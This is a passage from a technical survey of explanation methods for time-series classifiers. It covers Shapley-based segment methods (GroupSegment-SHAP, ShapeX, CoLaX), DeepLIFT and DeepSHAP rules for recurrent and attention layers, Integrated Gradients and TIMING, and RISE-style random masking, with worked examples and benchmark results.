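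The second step looks for change points within each group, separately for every series to be explained. At each possible cut, it computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the steps on the two sides:

MMD² = average similarity within the left side + average similarity within the right side − 2 × average similarity between the sides

The discrepancy between the two sides of a possible cut is near zero if both have the same distribution of values. If it is larger than shuffled data would usually produce (at the 5% level), the method cuts the series there and searches both parts again. Shuffling destroys the correlation between neighbouring steps, so the distribution of a smooth series can seem to change even when it doesn't. A minimum segment length and a maximum number of segments limit the cuts.

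The third step treats each segment of each channel group as a player, so every cell belongs to exactly one player. The fourth step estimates the players' Shapley values by permutation sampling, replacing hidden values with their channel's average.

An ECG with 12,000 cells ends up with about 32 players, or four segments in each of eight groups. The segments last about 2.5 seconds on average and cannot be shorter than one second. The resulting map can show that a pair of leads mattered early in the recording, but usually not which heartbeat mattered, let alone which part of the beat.

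Kim and Park tested the explanations by masking the highest-scored cells first and measuring the area under the curve of the rising loss, where larger is better. They compared five other SHAP methods on a bidirectional LSTM. GroupSegment-SHAP had the best result on all four datasets, though only two of them are classification tasks:

| Data and task | GroupSegment-SHAP | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
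| Phone motion sensors, classify activity | 3.955 | 3.453 (SequenceSHAP) |
| ECG, classify normal or abnormal | 0.171 | 0.132 (SequenceSHAP) |
| Electricity transformer, forecast load | 26.524 | 24.411 (TSHAP) |
| S&P 500, forecast next day's return | 5.94 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.70 × 10⁻⁵ (SequenceSHAP) |

SequenceSHAP, which came second on three datasets, also derives its segments from the data but uses the same segments for every channel. GroupSegment-SHAP stayed ahead when Kim and Park repeated the test on a transformer and on Mamba, another kind of sequence network.

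An ablation on the transformer data separates the effects of grouping the channels and finding the change points:

| | Segments at change points | Same number of fixed windows |
|---|---|---|
| Channels grouped by HSIC | 25.86 | 23.25 |
| Each channel on its own | 18.15 | 20.79 |

Change points helped only when the channels were grouped. Without groups, fixed windows did better, which fits the findings of Papadeas and colleagues. The choice of groups mattered more than the choice of time segments. On the motion data, HSIC groups scored 3.225, groups based on ordinary correlation 2.714, and separate channels 2.053. Random groups scored 1.680, worse than separate channels, and the order was the same on the other three datasets. Grouping unrelated channels therefore does harm, while cutting time in a slightly wrong place seems to matter less.

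Kim and Park tested the methods on synthetic series with 12 channels and 100 steps, in which one or two known blocks determined the output. They measured the overlap between the highlighted cells and the true ones, divided by the area that either covers. GroupSegment-SHAP averaged 0.403, which is 24.4% higher than SequenceSHAP's 0.324. Kim and Park warn that the test may favour GroupSegment-SHAP, their own method, because the true patterns were also blocks of channel groups and time segments.

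The GroupSegment-SHAP paper also reports that the method was 3.38 times as fast as TimeSHAP on the transformer data, averaged over four sampling budgets. The gap was wider on ECGs, where GroupSegment-SHAP took 2.4 seconds and TimeSHAP 29.7, but WindowSHAP took only 0.25 seconds. Part of GroupSegment-SHAP's running time goes to searching for change points, which it does afresh for every series.

### Learned shapes

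Splitting a series into windows or at change points ignores the class labels. A shapelet is a short pattern, such as the sharp spike of a heartbeat, that helps to tell classes apart. *SHAPEX* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses learned shapelets to choose the players, the units that receive Shapley values. It first trains a small set of patterns on labelled series, rewarding those that separate the classes, resemble real stretches of the data and differ from one another.

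To explain a new series, the method slides each pattern along it and marks the steps where the match exceeds a threshold. All steps that match the same pattern form one player. This helps with redundant evidence, such as the ten similar abnormal beats in the earlier ECG example, because hiding them all together reveals their effect. However, the explanation cannot show which beat was sufficient.

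The method hides a segment by drawing a straight line across the gap, which avoids sudden jumps. To save time, it uses only coalitions of segments that are directly or indirectly connected to the one being scored, so the values are no longer averages over all coalitions. It then takes the absolute value, which discards whether the segment raised or lowered the score, and divides it by the segment's length.

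Huang and colleagues tested ShapeX on ECGs in which reference labels mark the main spike of each beat. They scored the maps by the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 if every marked step ranks above every unmarked step. ShapeX reached 0.723, and the best competing method, TimeX++, reached 0.660. When ShapeX used patterns from ShapeFormer, an existing shapelet classifier, its score fell to 0.472, so the quality of the patterns matters a great deal. However, the labels reflect clinical knowledge rather than the classifier's behaviour.

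On two further datasets, replacing the learned segments with equal-length ones made the explanations worse. This seems to contradict Papadeas and colleagues, but the algorithms they tested looked for statistical changes and often returned nearly equal segments, while ShapeX learns from the labels and leaves out stretches that match no pattern. Results from a transformer on two datasets are also little evidence for a general conclusion. Learned shapes may well help when a class depends on one compact pattern, and add little when the evidence is spread out.

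Huang and colleagues also argue that their explanations are causal, because the Shapley value equals the average effect on the model's output of keeping a segment rather than masking it. The same is true of a fixed window or a single time step, since all Shapley values of this kind come from intervening on the input, so this is not a reason to prefer shapelets.

A more serious concern is that the method learns its patterns from the dataset's labels rather than from the classifier. If a classifier detects an illness from a faint hum in one hospital's machines, and no learned pattern matches the hum, then no player isolates it and the explanation can only divide credit among the patterns it has. The method also handles only single-channel series, and users must choose the number and length of the patterns and the matching threshold.

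### Shapes whose relevance depends on the rest of the series

The same pattern may mean different things in different series. A fast heartbeat is normal during exercise and worrying at rest. Zhang, Frazzetto and colleagues (2026), in *CoLaX*, published in November, argue that the choice of players should take this into account. Their method learns short patterns, as ShapeX does, together with a summary of the whole series. The summary gives each pattern k a weight w(k) between 0 and 1, and each time step t a context signal c(t), also between 0 and 1. These adjust the strength of the match A(t, k):

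A′(t, k) = w(k) × A(t, k) × (1 + α c(t))

where α controls the influence of the context signal. Each unbroken stretch in which A′ exceeds a threshold becomes a player, so two separate occurrences of a pattern get separate values.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5, a pattern matches with strength 0.7, and the last factor is 1.1. If the pattern's weight in a series is 0.9, the adjusted match is 0.69 and the occurrence becomes a player, but if the weight is 0.5, the adjusted match is 0.39 and the occurrence gets no score.

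The Shapley values come only from the classifier being explained, which always receives the whole series, so they would reflect context even without the new weights. The weights change which occurrences get a value. This can remove irrelevant matches from the map, but if the learned context is wrong, it can also remove a pattern to which the classifier responds strongly. Zhang and colleagues leave the steps outside all candidate segments unchanged, so the values add up to the difference between the score for the full series and the score with all the candidates masked. The total therefore excludes any evidence outside the candidates.

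CoLaX had the highest AUPRC on all four synthetic datasets, on average 30% higher than the best other method. Replacing the weights that vary between series with one fixed set reduced its average AUPRC from 0.888 to 0.637, slightly below ShapeX's average of 0.685. This is good evidence that the variation matters on these datasets. On one dataset, removing the context part entirely reduced AUPRC from 0.933 to 0.290. But ShapeX, which has no context part, reached 0.641 there, so the result for CoLaX without its context part is a poor guide to how well a method can do without context.

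In these datasets, the class depends on which pattern appears or how many times it appears. They differ from the motivating example, in which a background condition such as exercise changes the meaning of a heartbeat. CoLaX's advantage was also much smaller on real ECGs. Its AUPRC was 0.741 compared with ShapeX's 0.723, and ShapeX did better on the other two measures, which are precision and recall, each averaged over all thresholds.

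## DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP on sequence networks

DeepLIFT avoids the many classifier runs that Shapley estimators need. It makes one backward pass whether the input has 20 cells or 12,000, so users don't have to merge cells into windows first. But its original layer rules did not cover the layers specific to recurrent networks and transformers.

### Multipliers and the chain rule

For any neuron, let Δ stand for its activation on the input minus its activation on the baseline. Shrikumar and colleagues find the baseline activations by feeding the baseline through the network, so the choice made at the input fixes all of them. If the neurons x₁ to xₙ determine a later neuron t, DeepLIFT gives each a contribution C(xᵢ, t) such that

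C(x₁, t) + … + C(xₙ, t) = Δt

This requirement, called summation-to-delta, is the efficiency axiom of Shapley values applied inside the network. Dividing a contribution by the change that produced it gives a multiplier:

m(x, t) = C(x, t) / Δx

A multiplier resembles a derivative, but it measures the slope between two separate points rather than at one point. Multipliers also combine like derivatives. If x affects z through the neurons yⱼ, then

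m(x, z) = Σⱼ m(x, yⱼ) × m(yⱼ, z)

Software can therefore compute the multipliers backwards from the output, one layer at a time, as it does for gradients, and then multiply each cell's multiplier by that cell's difference from the baseline.

The Linear rule applies to weighted sums. An input with weight w contributes w × Δx, so its multiplier is w. Constant terms are the same for the input and the baseline, so they cancel and receive no attribution.

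The Rescale rule covers functions of a single input, such as the sigmoid, tanh and ReLU. It attributes the whole change in output to that input, so the multiplier is Δy / Δx. When Δx is close to zero, the rule uses the gradient instead to avoid dividing by a tiny number.

### The four cells, layer by layer

The toy classifier f = max(0, a + b − 1) + 0.5c is a network with one hidden unit, which applies a ReLU to a + b − 1. Moving from an all-zero baseline to the input a = 2, b = c = d = 1 raises the ReLU's input from −1 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2.

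The Rescale multiplier is the ReLU's change in output divided by its change in input, which is 2/3 here. The Linear rule gives a and b a weight of 1 each, so a receives 2 × 2/3 = 1.33 and b receives 1 × 2/3 = 0.67. Cell c bypasses the ReLU and receives 0.5, and d receives nothing.

| | a | b | c | d | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
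| Exact Shapley values | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

Multiplying the gradient by the input overshoots because the gradient is 1 wherever the hidden unit is active, so the product includes the part of a + b that only served to reach the threshold.

DeepLIFT's attributions sum to the correct total but split it differently from the Shapley values. The Rescale rule divides the hidden unit's change in proportion to the changes in a and b, which is 2 to 1. The Shapley split is 3 to 1, because a exceeds the threshold alone and b does not. DeepLIFT compares only the full input with the full baseline, so it never evaluates the case where a is visible and b is hidden.

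### Where gradients vanish or jump

The sigmoid and tanh functions in an LSTM flatten at both ends. Suppose a tanh unit's input goes from 0 on the baseline to 5 on the real series. Its output rises from 0 to 0.9999, close to its limit of 1, but its gradient at 5 is only 0.00018. Gradient times input assigns the input 0.0009, while Rescale assigns it 0.9999. In the earlier example of an output that rises with the sum of two inputs and then stays flat, Rescale assigns each input 0.5 even though the gradient is zero.

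ReLUs cause the opposite problem, a sudden jump in the score. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a unit that outputs max(0, x − 10). At x = 9.99, gradient times input gives x a score of zero. At x = 10.01, it gives x a score of 10.01 and the constant term −10, although the output has risen by only 0.01. DeepLIFT gives x a score of 0.01 at that point. If a noisy sensor reading hovered around such a threshold, its gradient times input score would switch between zero and a large value.

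Saturation at the network's output needs a separate fix. Suppose the classifier's probability is the sigmoid of x₁ + x₂, with a baseline of zero for both inputs. If x₁ = 100 and x₂ = 0, the probability rises from 0.5 to 1 and x₁ gets a contribution of 0.5. If both are 100, the probability still rises to 1, so x₁ gets only 0.25, although its effect on the sum is unchanged. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore explain the class score just before the sigmoid or softmax (the function that turns class scores into probabilities). For a softmax, they also subtract each cell's average contribution across all classes, because adding the same amount to every class score doesn't change the probabilities. Maps that explain the probability can differ considerably from maps that explain the score before the softmax, so anyone comparing papers should check which one each paper used.

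### When two signals must both be present

Rescale can give misleading attributions when one input cancels another. Suppose a classifier looks for patients whose heart rate and temperature are both high, and its score is the smaller of the two signals, each measured against normal. If the signals are 3 and 1 and their baselines are zero, a network can compute the score as 3 − max(0, 3 − 1) = 1.

The ReLU's input and output both go from 0 to 2, so its multiplier is 1. The heart rate contributes 3 directly and −3 through the ReLU, for a total of 0, so the temperature receives all of the attribution. Yet the score would be zero if either signal were missing.

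The RevealCancel rule splits the change in the ReLU's input into its positive part (+3, from heart rate) and its negative part (−1, from temperature), and gives each part its Shapley value in a two-player game. Adding +3 raises the ReLU's output by 3 if it comes first and by 2 if it comes second, for an average of 2.5. Adding −1 leaves the output unchanged if it comes first and lowers it by 1 if it comes second, for an average of −0.5. The heart rate's total is now 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, and the temperature's is also 0.5.

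RevealCancel separates positive from negative influences and then splits each group in proportion, as Rescale does. It makes no difference to the four cells, because a and b both increase the hidden unit's value and so fall into the same group.

Shrikumar and colleagues tested both rules on simulated DNA, which resembles a multichannel time series, with 200 positions and one channel for each of the four letters. The network had two one-dimensional convolutional layers, and one task was to detect sequences that contained two particular patterns together. With Rescale, one of the patterns occasionally got a score of zero or below even when both were present. Using RevealCancel in the final, fully connected layer corrected this, but using it in the convolutional layers as well added noise. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that a filter that does not fire has probably picked up only noise, which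 Rescale ignores but RevealCancel may treat as important. They therefore preferred Rescale for the convolutional layers and RevealCancel for the fully connected layer.

### Convolutions and pooling

A convolutional filter computes a weighted sum at each position, so the Linear rule applies to it. A filter nine steps wide covers each time step at up to nine positions, and the chain rule adds up the step's contributions from all of them. Averaging over time is also linear. If the network averages 100 positions before the output layer, each position has a multiplier of 1/100 for that average. Residual connections, which add an earlier layer's output to a later one, also fit the Linear rule. The original rules are therefore enough for a ResNet without max pooling.

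Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each window, and Shrikumar and colleagues left open how to assign credit through it. Captum assigns the whole difference between the real series' maximum and the baseline's maximum to the position of the larger one. The credit is negative if the baseline's maximum is larger.

Captum's DeepLIFT rule for max pooling handles redundant evidence poorly. Suppose a filter responds to two abnormal heartbeats with 5.0 and 4.9, its baseline response is zero, and the network keeps the maximum. The rule gives 5.0 to the first beat and zero to the second, while the Shapley values are 2.55 and 2.45. A little noise could also make the second response larger, which would move all the credit to the second beat. Networks that average over time avoid this problem.

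### Gates and attention

An LSTM updates its memory at every time step by adding two products:

new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × candidate value

Each gate is a sigmoid of a weighted sum, so it lies between 0 and 1 and controls how much passes through. The Linear and Rescale rules cover the gates and the candidate value, which is a tanh of a weighted sum. They do not cover the multiplications by the gates, since both factors change between the baseline and the input. Summation-to-delta does not determine how to divide the product's change between the two factors either, because it permits any split.

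The usual solution is to take the Shapley value of each factor. For a product g × h with baseline values g⁰ and h⁰, this gives

C(g) = ½ × Δg × (h + h⁰)
C(h) = ½ × Δh × (g + g⁰)

Suppose a gate g opens from 0.2 to 0.9 while a signal h goes from 0 to 1, so their product rises from 0 to 0.9. Opening the gate adds nothing if the signal is 0 and 0.7 if it is 1, so the gate gets the average, 0.35. The signal adds 0.2 through the nearly closed gate and 0.9 through the open one, so it gets 0.55. These sum to 0.9, whereas multiplying ordinary gradients by the changes would give 0.7 and 0.9, which sum to 1.6.

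The product rule keeps the total correct over any number of time steps, but the final map does not give exact Shapley values. The rule treats the gate and the signal as independent players, although the network computes both from the same series. An LSTM has three such products per memory unit at each time step, including the one at the output gate, so a series of 1,000 steps requires 3,000 splits per unit.

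Attention raises the same issue with larger matrices. Each position's output is a weighted average of value vectors. The weights are computed by multiplying query vectors by key vectors and applying a softmax, and the queries, keys and values all depend on the input. Captum's code for matrix multiplication applies the product rule to each pair of entries it multiplies, giving each factor a multiplier based on the average of the other factor's actual and baseline values. Treating the attention weights as constants would leave out the input's effect on them.

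### Which layers Captum and SHAP support

*Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, from the documentation of the genomics library tangermeme, notes that most PyTorch implementations keep a list of operations whose gradients they override, and that most of these implementations hide this from users. An operation missing from the list keeps its ordinary gradient, so the scores may not add up to f(x) − f(x⁰), even though the map still looks normal.

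Captum's list has grown to include many operations that recurrent networks and transformers use, though there are still important gaps:

| Part of the network | Treatment in Captum's DeepLift |
|---|---|
| Convolution, average pooling | ordinary gradient, which equals the Linear rule |
| ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, GELU | Rescale |
| Max pooling | all credit to one position |
| Products and matrix products written out in the code | Shapley product rule |
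| PyTorch's built-in LSTM, GRU and RNN layers | ordinary gradient |
| PyTorch's fused attention function | ordinary gradient |

Captum's DeepLift also lacks RevealCancel, so the combination that worked best on DNA is not available there. It supports only Rescale, according to *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, the project page for version 0.9.0.

According to its documentation, Captum cannot reach the sigmoids and tanhs inside built-in recurrent layers, which run as a single unit. The documentation suggests writing the LSTM or GRU (a recurrent layer with fewer gates) by hand. The code can still stop with an error if the network reuses an activation layer object, as when a hand-written LSTM applies one tanh object at every time step. Calling tanh as a function avoids the error.

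The fused attention function computes the query-key products, the softmax and the weighted average in one call, so DeepLIFT's rules for the separate operations never apply. The rules do apply when a transformer's code writes out these steps separately, but Captum's treatment of the softmax then depends on how it is coded. If the softmax is a layer object, Captum matches each output only with the input at the same position. Suppose two attention scores are both 0 on the baseline and the first rises to 1.1. The second weight falls from 0.5 to 0.25 although its own score has not changed, so Captum has no input change at that position to which it can assign the fall. If the softmax is called as a function, Captum applies separate rules to the exponentials, their sum and the division.

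According to SHAP's project description, DeepExplainer, SHAP's version of the method, uses Shapley equations for products, divisions, softmax and maxima, and its PyTorch support is preliminary. For PyTorch networks, SHAP's *Release notes* from December 2023 to version 0.52.0 in May 2026 list the addition of SELU activations, identity layers and flatten layers, but no recurrent or attention layers.

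SHAP's documentation still has a TensorFlow tutorial, *Keras LSTM for IMDB Sentiment Classification*, that applies DeepExplainer to an LSTM. But in *WIP: Fix tf lstm*, an unfinished change proposed on GitHub, a SHAP developer and a user both got scores of zero for an LSTM. The developer traced this to TensorFlow wrapping the layer's operations in a single call that hides them, and could not say when it would be fixed.

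Users can detect many of these failures by checking whether the scores add up to the change in output. DeepExplainer runs this check by default, while Captum reports the difference only on request. Scores with the correct total can still be divided wrongly among the inputs, as in the earlier example, where Rescale gave the whole score to temperature.

These gaps may explain part of an early result. Šimić and colleagues describe a 2019 comparison in which removing the values that DeepLIFT ranked highest caused one of the largest drops in confidence for convolutional networks, while plain gradient maps and SHAP worked best for LSTMs.

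### DeepSHAP: many baselines

A DeepLIFT map computed with a single baseline depends heavily on which baseline is chosen. DeepSHAP, which Captum calls DeepLiftShap, runs DeepLIFT against many baselines, typically a sample of training series, and averages the maps. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes the result as an approximate Shapley decomposition of the difference between f(x) and the average score of the baselines.

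In the toy case, an all-zeros baseline gives a = 1.33, b = 0.67, c = 0.5 and d = 0, and an all-ones baseline gives 1.0 to a and 0 to the other cells. The averages are a = 1.17, b = 0.33, c = 0.25 and d = 0. They sum to 1.75, which is the input's score of 2.5 minus the average baseline score of 0.75. Averaging the exact Shapley values over the same baselines gives 1.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, so adding baselines does not remove the error from Rescale.

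DeepSHAP's run time grows in proportion to the number of baselines. SHAP's documentation says that the error in the expected values shrinks with the square root of that number, and that 100 baselines give a good estimate and 1,000 a very good one. With 100 baselines, Captum runs 200 series through the network and does one backward pass. KernelSHAP needed 208,800 runs for the same number of baselines and only 20 windows.

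The quality of the average also depends on its baselines. Captum's documentation says that DeepLiftShap assumes independent input features, but neighbouring time steps are dependent.

### Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP

Integrated Gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced in 2017, deals with saturation in another way. It moves from the baseline to the input in a straight line and averages the gradient along the way:

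IG(i, t) = (x(i, t) − x⁰(i, t)) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x⁰ + α(x − x⁰)) / ∂x(i, t) dα

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x⁰), because integrating the gradient along the path from x⁰ to x gives the total change in f. Software replaces the integral with a sum over m points. *Deep Model Explainability*, an online textbook chapter, states that the resulting error in the total is proportional to 1/m.

For the four cells, the hidden unit at position α is 3α − 1, so it is active for the last two thirds of the path. The average gradient for a and b is 2/3, and the scores are again 1.33, 0.67, 0.5 and 0. With only five evenly spaced points (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9), three of the five gradients are 1, so the scores of a and b fall to 1.2 and 0.6, and the total is 2.3 instead of 2.5.

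Integrated Gradients matches DeepLIFT's Rescale rule in a network with one hidden layer and a linear output. A straight path through the inputs moves each hidden unit's input at a constant rate from its baseline value to its actual value. The activation's average slope over that range is the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input, which is the Rescale multiplier. The two methods can differ in deeper networks, where the inputs to later hidden units need not change at a constant rate.

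GradientSHAP replaces the integral with random sampling. In Captum's implementation, each sample adds random noise to the input, draws a baseline, picks a random point on the line between the two, and multiplies the gradient there by the difference between input and baseline. GradientSHAP is to Integrated Gradients roughly what DeepSHAP is to DeepLIFT. Captum's project page applies all four methods to a small network with one hidden layer and three inputs, using baselines at or very near zero:

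| Method | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | −0.592 | −1.550 | −1.007 |
| DeepLIFT | −0.592 | −1.550 | −1.007 |
| DeepLiftShap, 10 baselines | −0.592 | −1.549 | −1.008 |
| GradientSHAP, 4 samples | −0.154 | −1.623 | −1.584 |

Four samples are too few, because the first input gets only about a quarter of the score that the other methods give it. The noise is also a concern for long time series, because independent noise at every step makes a smooth signal jagged.

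### The same function written in two ways

A common objection to DeepLIFT is that its scores depend on how the network's code computes a function, even if the outputs are identical. In the smaller-of-two-signals example, Captum's DeepLIFT assigns heart rate a score of 0 and temperature a score of 1 when the function is written with a ReLU. When it is written with PyTorch's built-in minimum, each signal gets 0.5, because Captum has a separate Shapley rule for that operation.

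Integrated Gradients does not have this problem because it uses only the gradients of the whole function, and neither do exact Shapley values, which use only its outputs. But giving the same attributions for both versions does not make a method right. Integrated Gradients gives heart rate 0 and temperature 1 in both, because temperature is the smaller signal at every point on the path, while the exact Shapley values are 0.5 each.

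The objection matters more for sequence networks than for simple convolutional ones. A built-in LSTM and a hand-written copy with the same weights make the same predictions, but Captum's DeepLIFT produces different maps for them. The same happens with fused and written-out attention. Replacing a layer with a faster equivalent could therefore change a hospital's explanations without changing any diagnosis.

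### TIMING: Integrated Gradients for time series

With a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients computes gradients on scaled-down copies of the same time series. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) object in *TIMING* that this scaling preserves the relations between time steps, so the gradients never reflect what happens when those relations break. The scaled-down series may also be unlike anything in the training data.

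Jang and colleagues' method keeps random stretches of random channels at their real values while the rest of the series scales up from zero. A cell's score is its value times the average gradient at the points where that cell is being scaled. They prove that drawing new stretches at each point of a single path gives the same expected result as averaging many full runs with different random stretches, which would be slow. An explanation takes about 0.04 seconds on their hospital data.

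The method still doesn't depend on how the code computes the function, but its scores no longer add up to f(x) − f(x⁰), as the four cells show. If b stays at 1 while a scales up, the hidden unit is 2α, which is active along the whole path, so a gets a score of 2. If both scale up, a gets 1.33 as before. If b stays fixed half the time, a averages 1.67. By the same reasoning, b averages 0.83, and the total including c is 3.0 instead of 2.5.

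Jang and colleagues evaluated the scores with a new measure, the cumulative prediction difference. They remove the cells with the largest absolute scores one at a time and add up the absolute changes in the class probabilities. The usual approach removes many cells together, so opposite effects can cancel. If one cell raises a probability by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, removing both may change nothing, but the new measure counts both changes.

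They tested mainly on a one-layer GRU and six real datasets. Integrated Gradients was the best or joint-best of the existing methods on all six when zeros replaced the removed cells (higher is better):

| Data | Integrated Gradients | TIMING | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, predict death | 0.549 | 0.597 | 8.7% |
| Body sensors, classify activity | 0.573 | 0.602 | 5.1% |
| Boiler, detect faults | 0.752 | 1.578 | 109.8% |
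| Brain recordings, epilepsy | 0.054 | 0.060 | 11.1% |
| Silicon wafers, detect faults | 0.500 | 0.674 | 34.8% |
| Freezers, classify appliance | 0.405 | 0.409 | 1.0% |

The gains on the boiler and wafer data are large, but the freezer gain is negligible relative to a standard error of about 0.11. When the removed cells in the intensive-care data were replaced with averages, TIMING and GradientSHAP tied at 0.250 and Integrated Gradients scored 0.243, so the advantage there depends on how the test hides values.

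An ablation on the intensive-care data suggests that holding whole stretches of the input fixed, rather than random single cells, matters only a little. When 50 cells were removed, Integrated Gradients scored 0.342, a variant that held random single cells fixed scored up to 0.354, and TIMING, which holds whole stretches fixed, scored 0.366. DeepLIFT scored 0.142 in the same test. Its low score is unsurprising if the implementation passed ordinary gradients through the GRU, as Captum does with PyTorch's built-in GRU.

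The new measure is also biased, because it gives a high score to any ranking that makes the output swing up and down. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that alternating positive and negative cells would inflate it. On older measures that remove cells together, TIMING did far worse than Extrmask, a method that learns which cells to hide. After the top 20% of cells in the intensive-care data were removed, 97.5% of predictions stayed the same with TIMING's ranking and 93.2% with Extrmask's. TIMING's lead therefore holds for finding individual cells with strong effects in either direction, but not for finding the set of cells whose joint removal changes the prediction.

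## RISE: random masks over time, channels and frequencies

RISE averages a classifier's outputs over random masks, so it gives two networks that compute the same function the same map if it uses the same masks. DeepLIFT can give them different maps because it works through their layers. Petsiuk and colleagues designed RISE for photographs, and time series need different masks.

### The average output when a point is kept

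A mask M is a table of zeros and ones with the same shape as the input. Multiplying the input by the mask entry by entry, written x ⊙ M, keeps the values under the ones and sets the rest to zero. The RISE score of a point λ, such as one step of one channel, is

S(λ) = E[ f(x ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1 ]

This is the classifier's expected score over all the masks that keep λ. The number of possible masks doubles with every point, so RISE draws N of them at random and estimates

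S(λ) ≈ Σₙ f(x ⊙ Mₙ) × Mₙ(λ) / (N × p)

where p is the probability that a mask keeps a point, and N × p is therefore the expected number of masks that keep λ. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which classifies explanation methods by how they hide features and summarise the results, calls this summary the "mean when included". There is no regression to solve, and each run of the classifier counts towards every point that its mask keeps. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the method as "embarrassingly parallel", since no run depends on another.

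Petsiuk and colleagues do not hide points independently of one another. Scattered small changes can make a network's output swing, and there are far too many such masks to sample well. They draw a small random grid and enlarge it instead. For a series of 1,000 steps and a grid of 8 points, the recipe in one dimension is:

1. Draw 8 values, each 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise.
2. Stretch them to 9 × 125 = 1,125 values by linear interpolation, which turns the jumps between 0 and 1 into ramps.
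3. Cut out 1,000 consecutive values, starting at a random position between 0 and 125.

A grid of 8 points has only 256 on/off patterns, but the random start moves the borders of the hidden blocks from mask to mask. The ramps also let a mask partly hide a step.

### The four cells and the Banzhaf value

In the four-cell example, a mask that keeps each cell with probability 0.5 makes all 16 combinations equally likely. When a is visible, b is visible half the time, so the thresholded part of the score is 2 or 1 with equal probability and averages 1.5. Cell c adds 0.25 on average, so the RISE score of a is 1.75.

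| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score when kept (RISE) | 1.75 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Average score when dropped | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Kept minus dropped | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The classifier ignores d, yet d scores 1.00, which is the average output over all 16 masks. Subtracting that average from each score gives 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 and 0. A cell that lowers the classifier's output would then have a negative score, whereas its raw RISE score could still be positive. The differences in the last row are these numbers divided by 1 − p, which doubles them here.

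With p = 0.5, the average score when a feature is kept minus the average score when it is dropped is the feature's Banzhaf value. Like the Shapley value, it averages the effect of adding the feature to coalitions of other features. The Banzhaf value weights every coalition equally, so medium-sized coalitions dominate it because they are the most numerous. The Shapley value instead gives every coalition size the same total weight.

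The Shapley and Banzhaf values agree on the four cells. If a score is 1 when k particular cells are all visible and 0 otherwise, each of those cells has a Shapley value of 1/k and a Banzhaf value of 1/2^(k−1). These are equal for one or two cells, but for three cells they are 1/3 and 1/4. Any score over a set of cells is a weighted sum of such terms, and both values are linear in the score, so they always agree if no term involves more than two cells. With three-cell terms they can differ, and the Banzhaf values then need not add up to f(x) − f(x⁰).

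Redundant evidence widens the gap. Suppose the classifier's score is 1 if at least one of ten abnormal heartbeats is visible, and each mask hides every beat independently. Hiding one beat matters only when the other nine are already hidden, which happens in one mask out of 512 on average at p = 0.5. Each beat therefore has a Banzhaf value of about 0.002, compared with a Shapley value of 0.1. In raw RISE scores, a beat gets 1 and an irrelevant step gets 0.999, a difference that would be barely detectable with a few thousand masks. If the masks kept each beat with probability 0.1, the irrelevant step would get 0.65, while each beat would still get 1.

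### Steps that masks hide too rarely

*Masking time-series for eXplainable AI*, from the Netherlands eScience Center, describes the initial design of the time series masks in DIANNA, a library of explanation methods. Its developers wanted masks that hide blocks of neighbouring steps, with blocks of different lengths. The design draws a few random numbers between 0 and 1, interpolates them over the length of the series, and hides every step whose interpolated value falls below a threshold. The threshold is chosen so that each mask hides the intended share of steps.

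When masks are interpolated from a coarse grid of random numbers, some steps can be hidden more often than others. Suppose a series has three steps, the grid has two random numbers, and each mask hides only the step with the lowest value. The two end steps take the random numbers, and the middle step takes their average. The average is never the lowest of the three, so the middle step is never hidden and each end step is hidden half the time.

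RISE then produces a false peak because it divides every step's total by the same N × p. Suppose a classifier outputs 0.9 whatever its input. The intended keep probability is 2/3, so each end step gets 0.9 × (1/2) / (2/3) = 0.675 and the middle step gets 0.9 / (2/3) = 1.35. The middle step scores highest even though no step affects the output.

DIANNA avoids the false peak by stretching a slightly shorter piece of the grid over the series and shifting it by a random offset, so that every step is equally likely to lie close to a grid point. Petsiuk and colleagues avoid it by skipping the threshold, so that interpolated mask values average p at every position.

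Software packages also differ in their default settings, which decide how fine a pattern the map can show. DIANNA's *Source code for rise_timeseries* sets one group of defaults, and Euranova's *rise_ts*, the documentation of a library called MUPPET, gives another:

| | Masks | Grid | Chance of a 1 in the grid | Hidden values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE on photographs | 4,000 or 8,000 | 7 × 7 | 0.5 | zero |
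| DIANNA, time series | 1,000 | 8 over time | 0.5 | mean |
| MUPPET, time series | 800 | 7 over time, for each channel | 0.1 | zero, or random draws |

MUPPET draws its random values from a normal distribution fitted to the earlier measurements in the series. With DIANNA's default grid, neighbouring grid points in a ten-second ECG are more than a second apart, which is longer than a typical heartbeat. The resulting map can highlight part of the recording but can hardly separate one beat from the next, so users interested in single beats have to raise the resolution.

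### TimeREISE

In 2022, Mercier and colleagues introduced TimeREISE, which changes RISE in three ways. RISE applies one mask to all three colour channels of a photograph. On a time series, a shared mask would give every channel the same score at a given step. In the four-cell example, d would get 1.25, the same as b, because masks would always hide the two together. TimeREISE therefore draws a separate row of the mask for each channel.

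TimeREISE also combines masks of several densities (the share of the series left visible) and several granularities (the length of the hidden blocks). The ten heartbeats show why density matters. Granularity matters because a block much longer than the relevant pattern blurs it in the map, and a much shorter one may leave enough of the pattern visible for the classifier to recognise it. Petsiuk and colleagues had reported noisy maps for photographs with objects of varying size. TimeREISE draws N masks for each combination of settings, so three densities and three granularities require 9,000 classifier runs at 1,000 masks per combination.

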